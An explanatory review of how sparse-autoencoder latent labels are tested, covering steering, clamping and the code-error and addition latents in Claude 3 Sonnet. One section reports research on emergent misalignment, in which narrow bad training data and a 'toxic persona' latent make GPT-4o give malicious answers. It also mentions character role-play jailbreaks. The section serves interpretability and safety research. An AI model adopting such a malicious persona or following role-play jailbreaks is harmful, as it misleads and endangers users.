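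It remains unclear why Sonnet still worked at 10 times the bridge latent's maximum when Llama broke down at little more than twice. In Llama, 10 times the maximum would be 47.7, about three times the typical length of the whole activation at that layer, while the best strength was about half the typical length. Perhaps the latent's maximum is a much smaller fraction of Sonnet's activation, in which case a multiple of 10 could be a similar change relative to the activation's length. Anthropic left the units off some of its plots, so outsiders can't easily check this. Sonnet may also be more robust because it is a more capable model.

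Ronge and colleagues worked with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and public dictionaries of about 32,000 latents per layer. Their counterpart to the bridge latent was a coffee latent in layer 18, which responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Steering with a coefficient of 2 changed the favourite drink named in the model's output from a margarita to coffee. Their coefficients multiply the latent's direction, so they are not multiples of its maximum activation. Steering also worked with more abstract latents, including ones for sadness and for phrases such as "would have". It worked best in the middle layers. When applied to early layers it tended to cause chaotic output, and when applied to late ones it tended to have little effect.

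### When a latent detects a concept but steers elsewhere

Ronge and colleagues also found latents whose effects did not match their labels, which a language model had written from activating text:

| Label | Result of steering |
|---|---|
| Mentions of tennis | Soccer and basketball at a coefficient of 1, tennis at 2 |
| The effects of coffee on health | Coffee at 5, but tea first at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | The American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |
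| References to coffee | At −20, "casket" in place of "coffin" |

These cases have different causes. The last latent responds to the letters "coff", so its activations and its effect match and only the label is wrong. The pigeon latent might represent birds more generally, which would also be a labelling error. The tennis result may not be a real mismatch, because Ronge and colleagues show one sampled continuation per setting, and almost any small change to a model can turn one plausible sport into another. They present their findings as examples, not as a failure rate.

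A label can also identify the right subject without indicating the direction of the effect. In a 2024 study cited by Ronge and colleagues, Durmus and others at Anthropic steered with 29 latents. They found that latents with labels related to discrimination could affect discrimination in the output without predictably increasing or decreasing it. Coefficients between −5 and 5 did not significantly reduce the model's score on a general knowledge test, but Ronge and colleagues point out that this could mean some of the latents had little effect.

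Arad and colleagues gave broader evidence that a latent can detect a concept well but steer towards it poorly, or the reverse. They scored latents separately on input and output and found that few did well on both. Che and Li cite a 2026 audit by Galeone and others, which found that the direction that best detects made-up names can differ from the one that makes a model refuse to answer. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a direction that detects a concept well will also work well for steering.

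AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, compared SAE steering with simpler methods on Gemma models. It scores answers on the same three criteria as the Eiffel Tower test. According to Louapre, SAE steering scored about 0.2 out of 2 and prompting about 0.9. By the reasoning above, roughly 80% or more of the SAE-steered answers must have scored zero on at least one criterion.

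Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels caused much of this failure. They relabelled latents in Gemma 2 9B with the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A latent received a tag such as "baseball" if its activity reliably separated posts with that tag from the others. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. On several of the sites, the relabelled latents scored about as well at steering as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, had in AxBench. The relabelled latents still scored below prompting.

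Jørgensen and Hansen also removed the step that selected latents for their influence on the output, and performance fell only modestly. So in this experiment, latents that detected a tag well were usually also good at steering towards it.

This conflicts less with Arad and colleagues than it seems. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches and required each tag to have at least 50 posts, so their result applies to clear detectors of fairly common topics. The bridge latent is arguably such a detector. Most latents in a dictionary have not passed such a selection, so their automatic labels are much weaker evidence of what they will do.

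Steering with a latent can still be evidence of what the latent represents, even though prompting scored higher. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage as a way of controlling them, but we learn nothing about a particular latent from prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in products but still useful for testing labels.

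Comparing a latent with other steering directions is a better way to test whether it is special. Templeton and colleagues took seven latents that had steered Sonnet successfully. For each, they built an alternative direction by taking the average activation on one or two examples with the concept and subtracting the average on one or two examples without it. The alternative worked about as well in two cases and failed in the other five, including those for secrecy and code errors. But they had chosen these seven latents because they worked, and they tuned the alternatives by hand. They also expected that directions built from more examples might match or outperform the latents. In their view, the main advantage of a dictionary is that it can reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for.

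## Ruling out narrower readings: the code-error and addition latents

The top examples of the bridge latent suggest its label almost immediately. A latent known only to be active on a misspelt variable is harder to label, because it could be responding to typos, undefined variables, faulty Python or anything unexpected. Templeton and colleagues narrowed down the possible readings of two latents in Claude 3 Sonnet by writing short inputs that should activate the latent under some readings but not others. They looked for latents that are active on code because correctness can be defined precisely in programming.

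### Test inputs for the code-error latent

The study of latent 1M/1013764 began with an interactive Python session. The user defines a function `add(left, right)` that returns `left + rihgt`, then calls `add(1, 2)`. No variable called `rihgt` exists, so the call fails. The latent was active almost continuously once the text reached the misspelt name. The team then tried other inputs:

| Reading | Input | Latent | What the result rules out |
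|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in Python only | The same misspelling in C and in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp | Active | A latent limited to Python |
| Typos of any kind | "turn rihgt" in a request about walking directions | Inactive | A general typo detector, or one for the letters "rihgt" |
| Typos in code only | `1 / 0` | Active | A latent limited to misspelt names |
| Typos in code only | `repeat("hello", -1)`, where `repeat` prints a message a given number of times | Active | A latent limited to expressions that are wrong in themselves |

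A single active example in C is enough to refute "only in Python", but a single inactive example in English refutes only "every typo", not "most typos". The English typo also appears in ordinary prose in a chat request, so the example differs from the Python session in more than one way. A typo in a code comment, such as `# turn rihgt`, would be a better test because it would keep the programming context and leave the code correct.

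The function in the `repeat` example loops over `range(n)`. In Python, `range(-1)` is empty, so the call prints nothing and raises no error. The latent can therefore be active on code that runs without failing. It may respond to likely mistakes, or Sonnet may wrongly predict that this call will fail.

The team also looked through text from the dictionary's training data and found the latent active on these kinds of error:

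- array overflow
- asserting provably false claims, such as `1==2`
- calling a function with a string instead of an integer
- division by zero
- adding a string to an integer
- writing to a null pointer, which refers to no valid memory address
- exiting with a nonzero error code

They concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code. But they had not shown that it covers every kind of error, and they suspected that many other latents represent errors too.

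Later work supports that suspicion, though its scores should be read with caution. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on many latents at once to separate buggy Java functions from their corrected versions. The best F1 score was 0.89, but it came from a collection of only 90 bugs, a fifth of which were kept for testing. On a collection of artificial bugs, the best score from latents was 0.67, the same as calling every function buggy would get, since half of them were.

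### What clamping the code-error latent did

To test the latent's effect on Sonnet's output, the team clamped it in three experiments.

They first gave Sonnet a correct version of the session and clamped the latent to 3 times its maximum activation. In response to `add(1, 2)`, Sonnet invented a typical error message that didn't fit the code. According to the message, Python cannot add an integer to an integer, which is false. The message also included line numbers from a file called `add.py`, although the user had typed the function directly into the session.

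Next they restored the typo and clamped the latent to −5 times its maximum. Sonnet now gave the output 3, as if the code were correct, instead of reporting that `rihgt` was undefined.

Finally, Templeton and colleagues kept the negative clamp and added an extra `>>>` to the end of the prompt, which Python shows when it is ready for a new line of code. Sonnet rewrote the function with `right` spelled correctly. They warn that this result is "somewhat delicate" because it depends on details of the prompt, but they still think it points to a deep connection between the latent and the model's understanding of bugs.

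That last conclusion needs a control missing from the published comparison, which is the unclamped output for the prompt with the extra `>>>`. The unclamped output shown beside the corrected function is for the prompt without it. The extra line makes it look as if `add(1, 2)` printed nothing, and a user might well respond by retyping the function. Sonnet might have done the same, and corrected the spelling, without any clamping.

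Even with that control, one repair wouldn't show how often steering improves code. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) reported an equally striking example from Gemma 3 4B. When they steered with a latent associated with variables that store the best value found so far, a function that had just returned 0 became a working search that passed all three of its tests. Across their experiments, however, steering changed how programs used their variables much more often than it produced changed programs that passed their tests. The chosen directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones in producing these passing programs.

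In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) steered Gemma 2 2B with a latent that was active more often before the model wrote correct programs than before it wrote incorrect ones. Steering fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. The unsteered model solved 29.9% of the problems, so on 1,000 problems steering would fix about 28 programs and break about 44.

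### Readings that the inputs leave open

The inputs rule out several narrow labels, but at least three alternatives to "errors in code" remain: surprising code, text about crashes, and the expectation of an error message.

Some of the latent's strongest examples make the crash reading plausible. Templeton and colleagues show code containing the names `thisFunctionCrashes`, `hahahaICrash` and `notAValidPythonModule`. Another example is a program that contacts a web address beginning with `wrong.host` and handles the resulting failure. Programmers apparently wrote much of this text to demonstrate errors, so the words around the failing code also indicate that it will fail. The latent doesn't need such words, because it also fires on the `rihgt` session, which contains none. It could still respond to failure in general, including code that fails on purpose, such as a script designed to exit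 with a nonzero code.

The error-message reading is also hard to dismiss. In the published Python, C and Scheme sessions with the misspelling, an error message is the natural continuation. The clamping results also fit this reading, because raising the latent produced an error message and lowering it removed one. The `repeat` example is evidence against it only if Sonnet correctly predicts that Python will print nothing.

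Surprise in general is less likely, because "rihgt" is also unexpected in English prose. But the latent could respond to surprising tokens in code. To separate these readings, one could use inputs like the following, for which each reading makes a different set of predictions:

| Input | Error in the code | Surprising code | Text about crashes | Error message expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rihgt = 2` on the first line, then the original function | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
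| A function named `thisFunctionCrashes` that has already run twice without trouble | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A function named `add` that returns `left - right` | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| `math.sqrt(4)` without importing `math`, a common mistake | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The input with `rihgt = 2` is especially useful because it leaves the function from the original session unchanged, but the extra line makes the code valid, so `add(1, 2)` correctly returns 3. If the latent were as active on the misspelt name as before, "errors in code" would be too strong a label, though "likely mistakes in code" might still fit. One can also test for surprise directly by checking whether the latent's activation on correct code rises as the model's probability for each token falls.

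Such tests can change a label considerably. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes several explanations for a latent, writes text to test each one and revises the explanations based on the measured activations. One latent in Gemma 2 9B had a public label about Java exceptions, which are used to report errors. The tests suggested that it mainly detected the string "IllegalArgument". Another latent, in Gemma 2 2B, kept a broader label after testing. It was active on code for locking shared data in Python, C++ and Java but inactive on "He turned the lock on the door", much as the code-error latent was inactive on the typo in prose.

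### Weak activations and the negative clamp

As with the bridge latent, critics objected that the code-error latent's weak activations were unexplained, and that several other weakly active latents might together represent an error.

The negative-clamping result partly answers this objection. If those other latents mattered most, changing 1M/1013764 alone should have had little effect, yet it made Sonnet ignore the bug. But a large enough change to one latent could overwhelm the others' contributions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the latent's maximum activation is 10, its activation on the typo is 8, and several weakly active latents together contribute another 4 along the same direction. Setting the latent to zero would leave their 4 in place, while clamping it to −50 would take the total from 12 to −46. The experiment therefore shows that pushing far enough against this direction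 suppresses the error message, but not that this latent normally carries most of the information about the error.

The experiment provides even less evidence about what 1M/1013764 does when it is weakly active. Sonnet still produced a sensible number under the clamp, so it could still follow the session, but the clamp could affect other tasks differently. A direct test would set the latent to zero only where it is weakly active and measure how much worse the model's predictions became on a large sample of ordinary text and code.

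### The addition latent

Templeton and colleagues investigated latent 1M/697189 in the same way. It is active on the names of functions that add numbers, and at the end of definitions of such functions. They tested it as follows:

| Reading | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any function, or the name `bar` | Define `bar` to add, then define it to multiply | Active on `bar` only when it adds |
| A plus sign in the function itself | Let `bar` call `foo`, which adds, or `goo`, which multiplies | Active on `bar` only when it calls `foo` |
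| A pattern that Sonnet doesn't use | Estimate each latent's effect when Sonnet works out the result of code with an addition function | Among the ten latents with the largest estimated effects |
| No influence on what Sonnet takes the code to do | Clamp the latent to 5 times its maximum on code that multiplies | Sonnet treats the multiplication as addition |

The test with `foo` and `goo` is the best controlled in either study. Both versions of the program contain the same addition and multiplication functions, and differ only in which one `bar` calls. Neither definition of `bar` contains a plus sign, so a latent that only detected plus signs in the function's own body would be inactive on both. To respond correctly, the latent must reflect information from an earlier definition.

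The latent could still be responding to calls to `foo`, or to the first function in the file, because `foo` adds and comes first in both programs. Swapping the bodies of `foo` and `goo` would rule this out. Other useful tests would use functions that add without a plus sign, such as `sum([x, y])`, and functions that use a plus sign to join two strings.

The third test's estimates, called attributions, use the latent's actual activation on the code, so they avoid the extreme values used in clamping. But they are approximate, and a top-ten ranking doesn't show how much of the computation depends on this latent.

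In the clamping test, a function returned `x * y` and the program called it with 1 and 2. Sonnet normally gives the correct output, 2. With the latent clamped, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its arguments. This is more precise evidence than the invented error message because both the answer and the explanation match addition, whereas general confusion could have produced any wrong answer.

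Ronge and colleagues adopt a stricter standard from Freiesleben, who illustrates it with addition. A part of a network represents addition if it is active every time the network adds, and if removing it stops the network from solving common addition problems that it could solve before. Nobody has shown that 1M/697189 meets this standard. Templeton and colleagues did not report removing it, or testing whether it is active on sums outside code, such as "What is 17 plus 25?". The latent might represent the fact that a function adds, while other parts of Sonnet calculate the sum.

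A few clear examples can also overstate how closely a latent follows what code does. Vasson and colleagues compared 1,698 pairs of programs, each an original and an edited version in which one variable no longer played the same part. In the five models they tested, the best single latents scored the original higher in only 62% to 71% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers using the model's full activations reached 81% to 88%. These latents tracked how variables change rather than whether functions add, and the models were probably much weaker than Sonnet at some of this, so the result doesn't predict a score for 1M/697189. But a latent that is right 70% of the time would still get three pairs in a row right about a third of the time.

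### Larger sets of test inputs

The published tests of the code-error latent use six hand-written inputs. These were enough to reject several simple labels, but far too few to estimate how often the latent misses errors or activates on correct code. Tahimic and Cheng show why such rates need a baseline. They looked for a latent that predicted, before Gemma began writing a program, whether the program would be wrong. The best one had an F1 score of 0.821, and they suggested using it as an alarm. But about 70% of the programs were wrong, so an alarm that went off for every program would also score about 0.82. When they ranked programs by the latent's activation, an incorrect program ranked above a correct one only about 60% of the time.

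Automatically generated pairs would make it easier to measure such rates. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) created faulty programs with 20 kinds of small edit, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b` or deleting a statement. The two programs in each pair differ only in the fault, so an investigator could check whether a latent is more active on the faulty version. Success on such pairs might not carry over to ordinary bugs. On one benchmark, a direction they derived from their pairs separated correct from faulty versions with high accuracy, but it didn't transfer to picking out correct programs among those written by language models.

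Another approach is to search for counterexamples. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied latents that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They first inserted a few of the words that activated each latent most into ordinary text. This raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For 248 of the rest, they used a language model to look for ordinary text that activated the latent strongly and for paraphrases of reasoning that left it almost inactive. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning latent.

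The same method could also test the crash reading of 1M/1013764. One could add words such as "crash" and "undefined" to the comments in correct programs, and rewrite faulty programs so that only the fault suggests a problem. But a persistent search will find exceptions for almost any detector, so one should also run the same search on a latent with a well-established label and compare how hard the exceptions are to find.

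AI agents can now write many of these inputs. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), agents searched a dictionary for latents that matched given concepts and wrote, on average, between about 33 and 115 texts per investigation. While looking for a cat latent, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that activated at 33 on sentences about cats. It then tested the candidate on "Copycat killer", where the activation was 44, and correctly rejected it because it detected the letters "cat".

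However, the agents often misread their own results. GLM-5.2 chose a latent for descriptions of medical symptoms and wrote the right test for it, a patient history without any symptoms. The latent had an activation of 70 on that text, but GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible.

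## Investigations that changed or limited the first label

A label describes how a latent behaved on the inputs that someone examined, and it may not hold for others. Templeton and colleagues, for example, tested the "errors in code" latent on a misspelt variable in Python, C and Scheme. Those tests don't show whether the label also holds for database queries or spreadsheet formulas.

A latent can have a high overall score and still have a label with a narrow scope, because the score is an average over all kinds of input. For sensitivity,

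P(f > 0 | context) = Σₖ P(k | context) × P(f > 0 | context, k)

where k runs over the kinds of input, such as languages. Suppose a latent is active on 93% of the English passages about its concept but on none of the Serbian ones. If 0.25% of all passages about the concept are in Serbian and the rest are in English, the overall sensitivity is 92.8%. That figure looks good, but anyone who used the latent to monitor Serbian text would find nothing.

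### Letters instead of meanings

The Llama latent labeled "references to coffee" really responds to the letters "coff". Ronge and colleagues also examined another latent with a misleading label, latent 6893 in layer 18, whose automatic label is the word "Morocco" and related concepts. An obvious steering test supported this label. The model completed "A country in North Africa is called" with "Algeria" without steering, and with "Morocco" at a steering coefficient of 10.

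But the latent was also active on words such as "moral", which share letters with "Morocco" but are unrelated in meaning. When Ronge and colleagues used the latent to steer the model with a coefficient of 15 after the words "My day starts", the output mentioned the morning three times and never mentioned Morocco. They suggest that the latent represents the token "mor".

The North Africa prompt could not have exposed the mistake, because a latent for the country and a latent for the letters would both predict the same answer. The second prompt is a better test but not decisive, since most days start in the morning and the study shows only one continuation per setting. A stronger test would count words over many continuations of neutral prompts, where a latent for the country should make "Casablanca" more likely and a latent for the letters should favour "morsel".

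Another latent in the same layer, number 14711, was labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", which was too narrow. The latent is also active on "exposure" in photography, and steering with a coefficient of −10 removed the word from a sentence about camera settings. The label "the word 'exposure'" would fit both results. It fits a third result less well, because the same steering removed advice about protective glasses from a text on chemical experiments, and that advice didn't contain the word. The latent may combine the word with the idea of a hazard, or the steering may have changed that one sampled reply in a way unrelated to what the latent represents.

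Latent 7546 was labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it is inactive on the word "coffee" alone and active in "cup of coffee", "cup of poison" and "We drank poison". A better label would be "what somebody drinks".

Labels can also suggest differences between latents that their activations don't show. Layer 18 has five latents with labels about coffee, including one for café culture and one for coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label, such as "latte art" for café culture, and measured the activation of all five latents on all fifty terms. The intended latent was the most active for only two of the five lists. However, the terms had no surrounding text, which clearly affects the activation of latent 7546, so a test with full sentences might separate the latents better.

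### The same sentence in another alphabet

Karne's Serbian experiment directly tests a label's scope, because the two Serbian versions of a sentence differ only in their alphabet. In Gemma-3-27B, latent 4327 in layer 40, labeled "Olympic athletes", is active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian with Latin letters, but not in Serbian with Cyrillic letters. Some latents show the opposite pattern. Latent 8424 in the same layer, labeled "diseases and conditions", is inactive on a sentence about infectious diseases only when it is in Serbian with Latin letters.

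The average disadvantage of Cyrillic grows with depth. At layer 16, the latents missed 20.8% of the sentences in Latin letters and 21.3% in Cyrillic. At layer 53, they missed 25.6% and 34.6%. Karne suggests that later layers may favour forms of text that are common in the training data, since Serbian websites use Latin letters more often than Cyrillic, but the experiment can't confirm this.

Karne recorded only the latents active on the last token of each sentence, so the "Olympic athletes" latent could have responded to the Cyrillic word for "skier" and still counted as a miss. A miss is therefore weaker evidence here than in Anthropic's 2024 snippet test, where activity on any token counted.

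Karne also read 60 of the misses and found a different fault. The label fitted the latent's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of these cases, but only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept, even counting partial matches. In the other 42%, the latent had been active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that didn't contain its concept. In one published example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. Such a label is already wrong in English, so the Serbian miss is a secondary problem. The percentages are rough because Karne did this reading alone and knew which alphabet each miss involved.

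The alphabet also matters less overall than these cases might suggest. Karne measured the overlap between the two Serbian versions by dividing the number of latents active on both by the number active on either, and the average over all layers was 0.73. If each version activated 15 latents, they would share about 13. The study of Hindi and other languages in Latin letters had typically found overlaps below 0.3. Karne points out that romanized text is mostly artificial and rare in training data, so romanizing a text changes more than its script. The low overlaps therefore give weaker support for reading the Arabic latent, A/1/3450, as a detector of letters.

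The revised claim is that the "Olympic athletes" label holds for some text in English, Russian and Serbian with Latin letters. Karne didn't ablate or steer with the latents, so the result limits the description of when they are active but doesn't show what effects they have.

### A prophage latent in eighty genomes

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from many species. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes training a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of the model. The published study of Evo 2 associated one latent, f/19746, with prophages (viral genomes inserted into a host's DNA) across bacteria and archaea.

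In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested this latent on 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, in which experts had marked 386 prophages. The latent was cleanly active on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy throughout or active on scattered regions unrelated to prophages.

They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between yes-or-no predictions and the right answers:

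| Method | Average coefficient |
|---|---|
| Latent f/19746 | 0.636 |
| Small classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| geNomad, which also searches for known viral genes | 0.794 |

A latent with 64% specificity and 64% sensitivity would score about 0.636 by the approximation √(specificity × sensitivity). But 0.636 is the score for the latent's signal after it was rescaled for each genome and smoothed, and neighbouring regions were merged. Such processing raised the classifier's coefficient from 0.439 to 0.680, so the latent's unprocessed activations would probably score considerably lower.

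But some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions that at least two models had flagged but the experts had not marked. They judged 22 to be likely viral genomes and another 92 to be possible ones. Others were different kinds of mobile DNA that resemble prophages. Like the proxies for DNA and base64, the expert annotations may miss real examples.

The evidence supports a label such as "prophages, in some bacterial genomes". Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or that it may spread the information over several units. They didn't ablate the latent, so the test doesn't show whether Evo 2 uses it to predict DNA.

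### Toxic speech or a toxic character

Researchers at OpenAI first described one latent in GPT-4o as representing a kind of text, then revised this to a kind of character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied why training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it respond maliciously to unrelated questions. The researchers ranked the 2.1 million latents in their dictionary by how much each one's average activation on 44 test questions rose after such training. They then steered the original GPT-4o with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious, illegal or unethical answers.

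Latent #10 had the strongest effect. The general text that activated it most strongly suggested the description "toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships", and much of it was quotations from morally questionable characters. The latent was also strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially ones that tell the model to play a character. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. The team therefore called it the "toxic persona" latent.

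Wang and colleagues selected the latent for its ability to produce bad answers, so that ability can't confirm the label. The text that activates the latent is better evidence, because it played no part in the selection and suggests the same kind of character as the steered answers. Subtracting the latent's direction also reduced bad answers in models that had already become misaligned.

Calling latent #10 "the misalignment latent" would be too broad. In later tests with more varied questions, steering with it produced more recommendations to break the law, but not more factual errors. Steering with latent #31, which is for sarcasm and satire, did produce factual errors.

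The change in the latent's activation perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across the kinds of training data the team compared. Its activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas the models began giving bad answers at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But these models all came from GPT-4o, which also wrote the training examples, so the latent may not work as a detector for other models or for training data with human-written mistakes.

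Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related latents in four open-weight models. Steering with single latents raised the rate of misaligned behaviour in aligned models to as much as 62%, and lowered it in misaligned models to nearly their original rates. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

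This supports the view that the latent represents toxic characters, but villains also tend to use toxic language, so it may represent toxic speech instead. One could test this by comparing how strongly the latent responds to a villain's politely worded plan and to an insulting quarrel between ordinary people. It should respond more to the plan if it represents toxic characters, and more to the quarrel if it represents toxic speech.

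### Latents that are active almost everywhere

Some latents are active so often that no label about a topic can fit. Ronge and colleagues found that a Llama latent with a label about climate change was active on 96.67% of tokens. If 1% of tokens were about climate change, at most about 1% of the tokens that activated the latent could be about it.

An experiment in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) shows that dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, are caused by something in the model's activations. Researchers had suspected that they were by-products of training the autoencoder. The team removed the directions of the dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new dictionary on what remained. It had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents,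 dense latents appeared again.

Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Since a latent's activation can't be negative, the dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

The text that activates one such pair, 13748 and 14325, has no clear pattern. The pair's direction lies largely in a part of the residual stream that has little direct effect on the next-token scores. But Sun and colleagues found that ablating the pair lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, meaning that the probability was concentrated on fewer tokens. Latent 14325 had a much larger effect than randomly chosen latents.

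The pair can do this through the divisor in the final normalization. Suppose one token scores 4 higher than its only rival, which gives it a probability of 98%. If activity in an otherwise unused direction doubles the divisor, the lead shrinks to 2 and the probability to 88%. When Sun and colleagues kept the divisor fixed during the ablation, entropy changed much less, as expected if the pair acts through the divisor. The label therefore changed from "by-product of training" to "helps to set how confident the prediction is", which describes an effect instead of a kind of text.

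For another pair of latents, 7541 and 2009 in layer 12, a label may hold for only one document. In one text, the first latent was active on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another, the first was active on healthcare and the second on a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered towards each latent and had a language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The judgement was unclear in 4.3% of cases when the examples came from the same document, but in 71.1% when they came from other documents.

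Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the pair of latents tracks whichever subject is current. The comparison is suggestive, but a continuation of a casino story would rarely resemble examples about healthcare even if the latents had a fixed, very abstract meaning. Sun and colleagues accept that they can't easily rule out such a meaning.

### Edits of unequal size

Researchers often support a label by editing the input. If removing a concept changes a latent's activity more than a control edit does, the latent seems to represent the concept. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the size of the two edits. The paper uses recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG), where researchers can measure exactly how much an edit changes the signal.

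Researchers removed alpha waves (defined as 8 to 12 Hz) from EEG signals and, as a control, removed frequencies from 30 to 34 Hz. Averaged over 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, the change in how often latents were active was 7.33 times as large for alpha waves as for the control. But EEG signals are stronger at low frequencies, so removing alpha waves also changed the input 3.4 to 8.3 times as much as the control did, depending on the dataset. The larger effect on latents is therefore not enough to show that the dictionary contains latents for alpha waves.

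Cao and colleagues then weakened the larger edit in each recording until both changed the signal equally. The average ratio fell to 1.42, and the ratio was above 1 in 19 of the 27 combinations. The 1.42 figure is rough because they matched the edits on only one measure of size, and one dataset had only two test subjects and another had four.

They divide the possible claims according to what they had measured:

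| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Latents respond when alpha waves disappear | Measured |
| They respond more than to one control edit of equal size | Measured |
| They respond more than to equal edits in general | Not established |
| Selected latents vary with alpha waves in unedited recordings | Measured, but the association is weak |

In the unedited recordings, the selected latents had an average correlation of −0.07 with the strength of alpha waves. The average absolute correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.10 for other latents about equally active. Some of the selected latents therefore became more active with stronger alpha waves and others less active, which would make "alpha detector" a poor label for the group. The study doesn't test any one latent closely, and nobody has measured how large the same problem is for language models.

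### Whether the earlier checks would have found these faults

The checks that Bricken, Templeton and their colleagues used would have found some of these faults but not others:

| First label | What corrected it | Would the 2023 and 2024 checks have worked? |
|---|---|---|
| "Morocco" | Unrelated words with the same letters | Probably, since random examples from the whole activation range should include some |
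| "Olympic athletes" | One sentence in two alphabets | Unlikely, because random samples contain very little Serbian |
| Prophages | Expert annotations in many species | Partly, because one overall correlation would not show which genomes cause the errors |
| "Toxic speech" | Jailbreaks, steering and varied questions | Partly, because steering would reveal the character but not the limits of its effect |
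| By-product of training | Retraining, then ablation with the divisor fixed | Partly, because ordinary ablation would show an effect without explaining it |
| Alpha waves | A control edit of equal size | Only if the test inputs happened to differ equally, as they nearly did for the addition latent |

Logit weights would have been particularly misleading for the entropy pair, because the pair acts by changing a divisor that those weights leave out. The language check on the bridge latent is closer to Karne's test, but it didn't test the same language in a second alphabet.

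We can't estimate from these cases what share of labels is wrong. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to caution against generalizing from successes, and Wang and colleagues selected ten latents out of 2.1 million for their effects. Sun and colleagues give detailed steering results for the pairs that responded best. Karne's percentages come from a defined group of latents, but that group includes only those active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence.

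## The hours one investigation takes, multiplied by a dictionary

Investigating every latent would be the surest way to find out how many labels in a dictionary are wrong. Whether anyone could do that depends on how long one investigation takes, and researchers have published very little about this. There seems to be no public record of how many hours the Arabic or Golden Gate Bridge studies took, although the papers list who did the work, how many latents they rated and which tools they built first.

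### Who did the work in 2023

Bricken and colleagues name seven people who contributed to an effort to analyse many latents in detail, and imply that there were others. Much of the work went into methods. Chris Olah developed the plots that break down a latent's activations by proxy score, Joshua Batson developed the plots that compare logit weights, and Tom Henighan developed the displays of pinned text. Brian Chen built the interface for browsing latents, and Adly Templeton wrote the software for ablating them in bulk. The acknowledgements also list 18 colleagues who gave feedback, many of whom also explored latents at a "Feature Party".

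Dividing this effort by the number of latents doesn't show how long each one takes, because most of the work doesn't have to be repeated. The first plot of activations by proxy score might have taken days and the fourth a few minutes.

The team's blinded rating study, in which the median latent scored 12 out of 14 and the median neuron 0, is a better guide to the work that each new latent requires. The rater was Adam Jermyn, one of the authors. The team had divided the activation range of each latent or neuron into 11 equal intervals. Jermyn formed an interpretation of the whole unit, then scored individual intervals against it, using this rubric (the example scores are invented):

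| Question | Scale | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 | 3 |
| How well do the most active tokens fit it? | 0–5 | 4 |
| How well do the tokens with positive logit weights fit it? | 0–3 | 2 |
| If some of those tokens don't fit, are their weights clearly separated in size from the rest? | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 | 2 |
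| Total | 0–14 | 12 |

The scales add up to 15, but the maximum score is 14, because a unit can earn the point for separation only if some tokens don't fit, and in that case it scores at most 2 on the previous question. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, or about 2.5 each. The team says the sample is small because the approach is "labor intensive". Even if all 162 had been latents, they would have made up 4% of the dictionary.

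A score of 12 also shows much less than the Arabic study did. The last question is about how narrow the interpretation is, so "Arabic script" should score higher than "foreign text", but it doesn't measure how often Arabic script is present when the latent is active. The rubric has no questions about sensitivity, ablation, similar neurons or matches in a second model. With only one rater, the study also can't show how closely another person would have agreed.

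### Labelling and investigating

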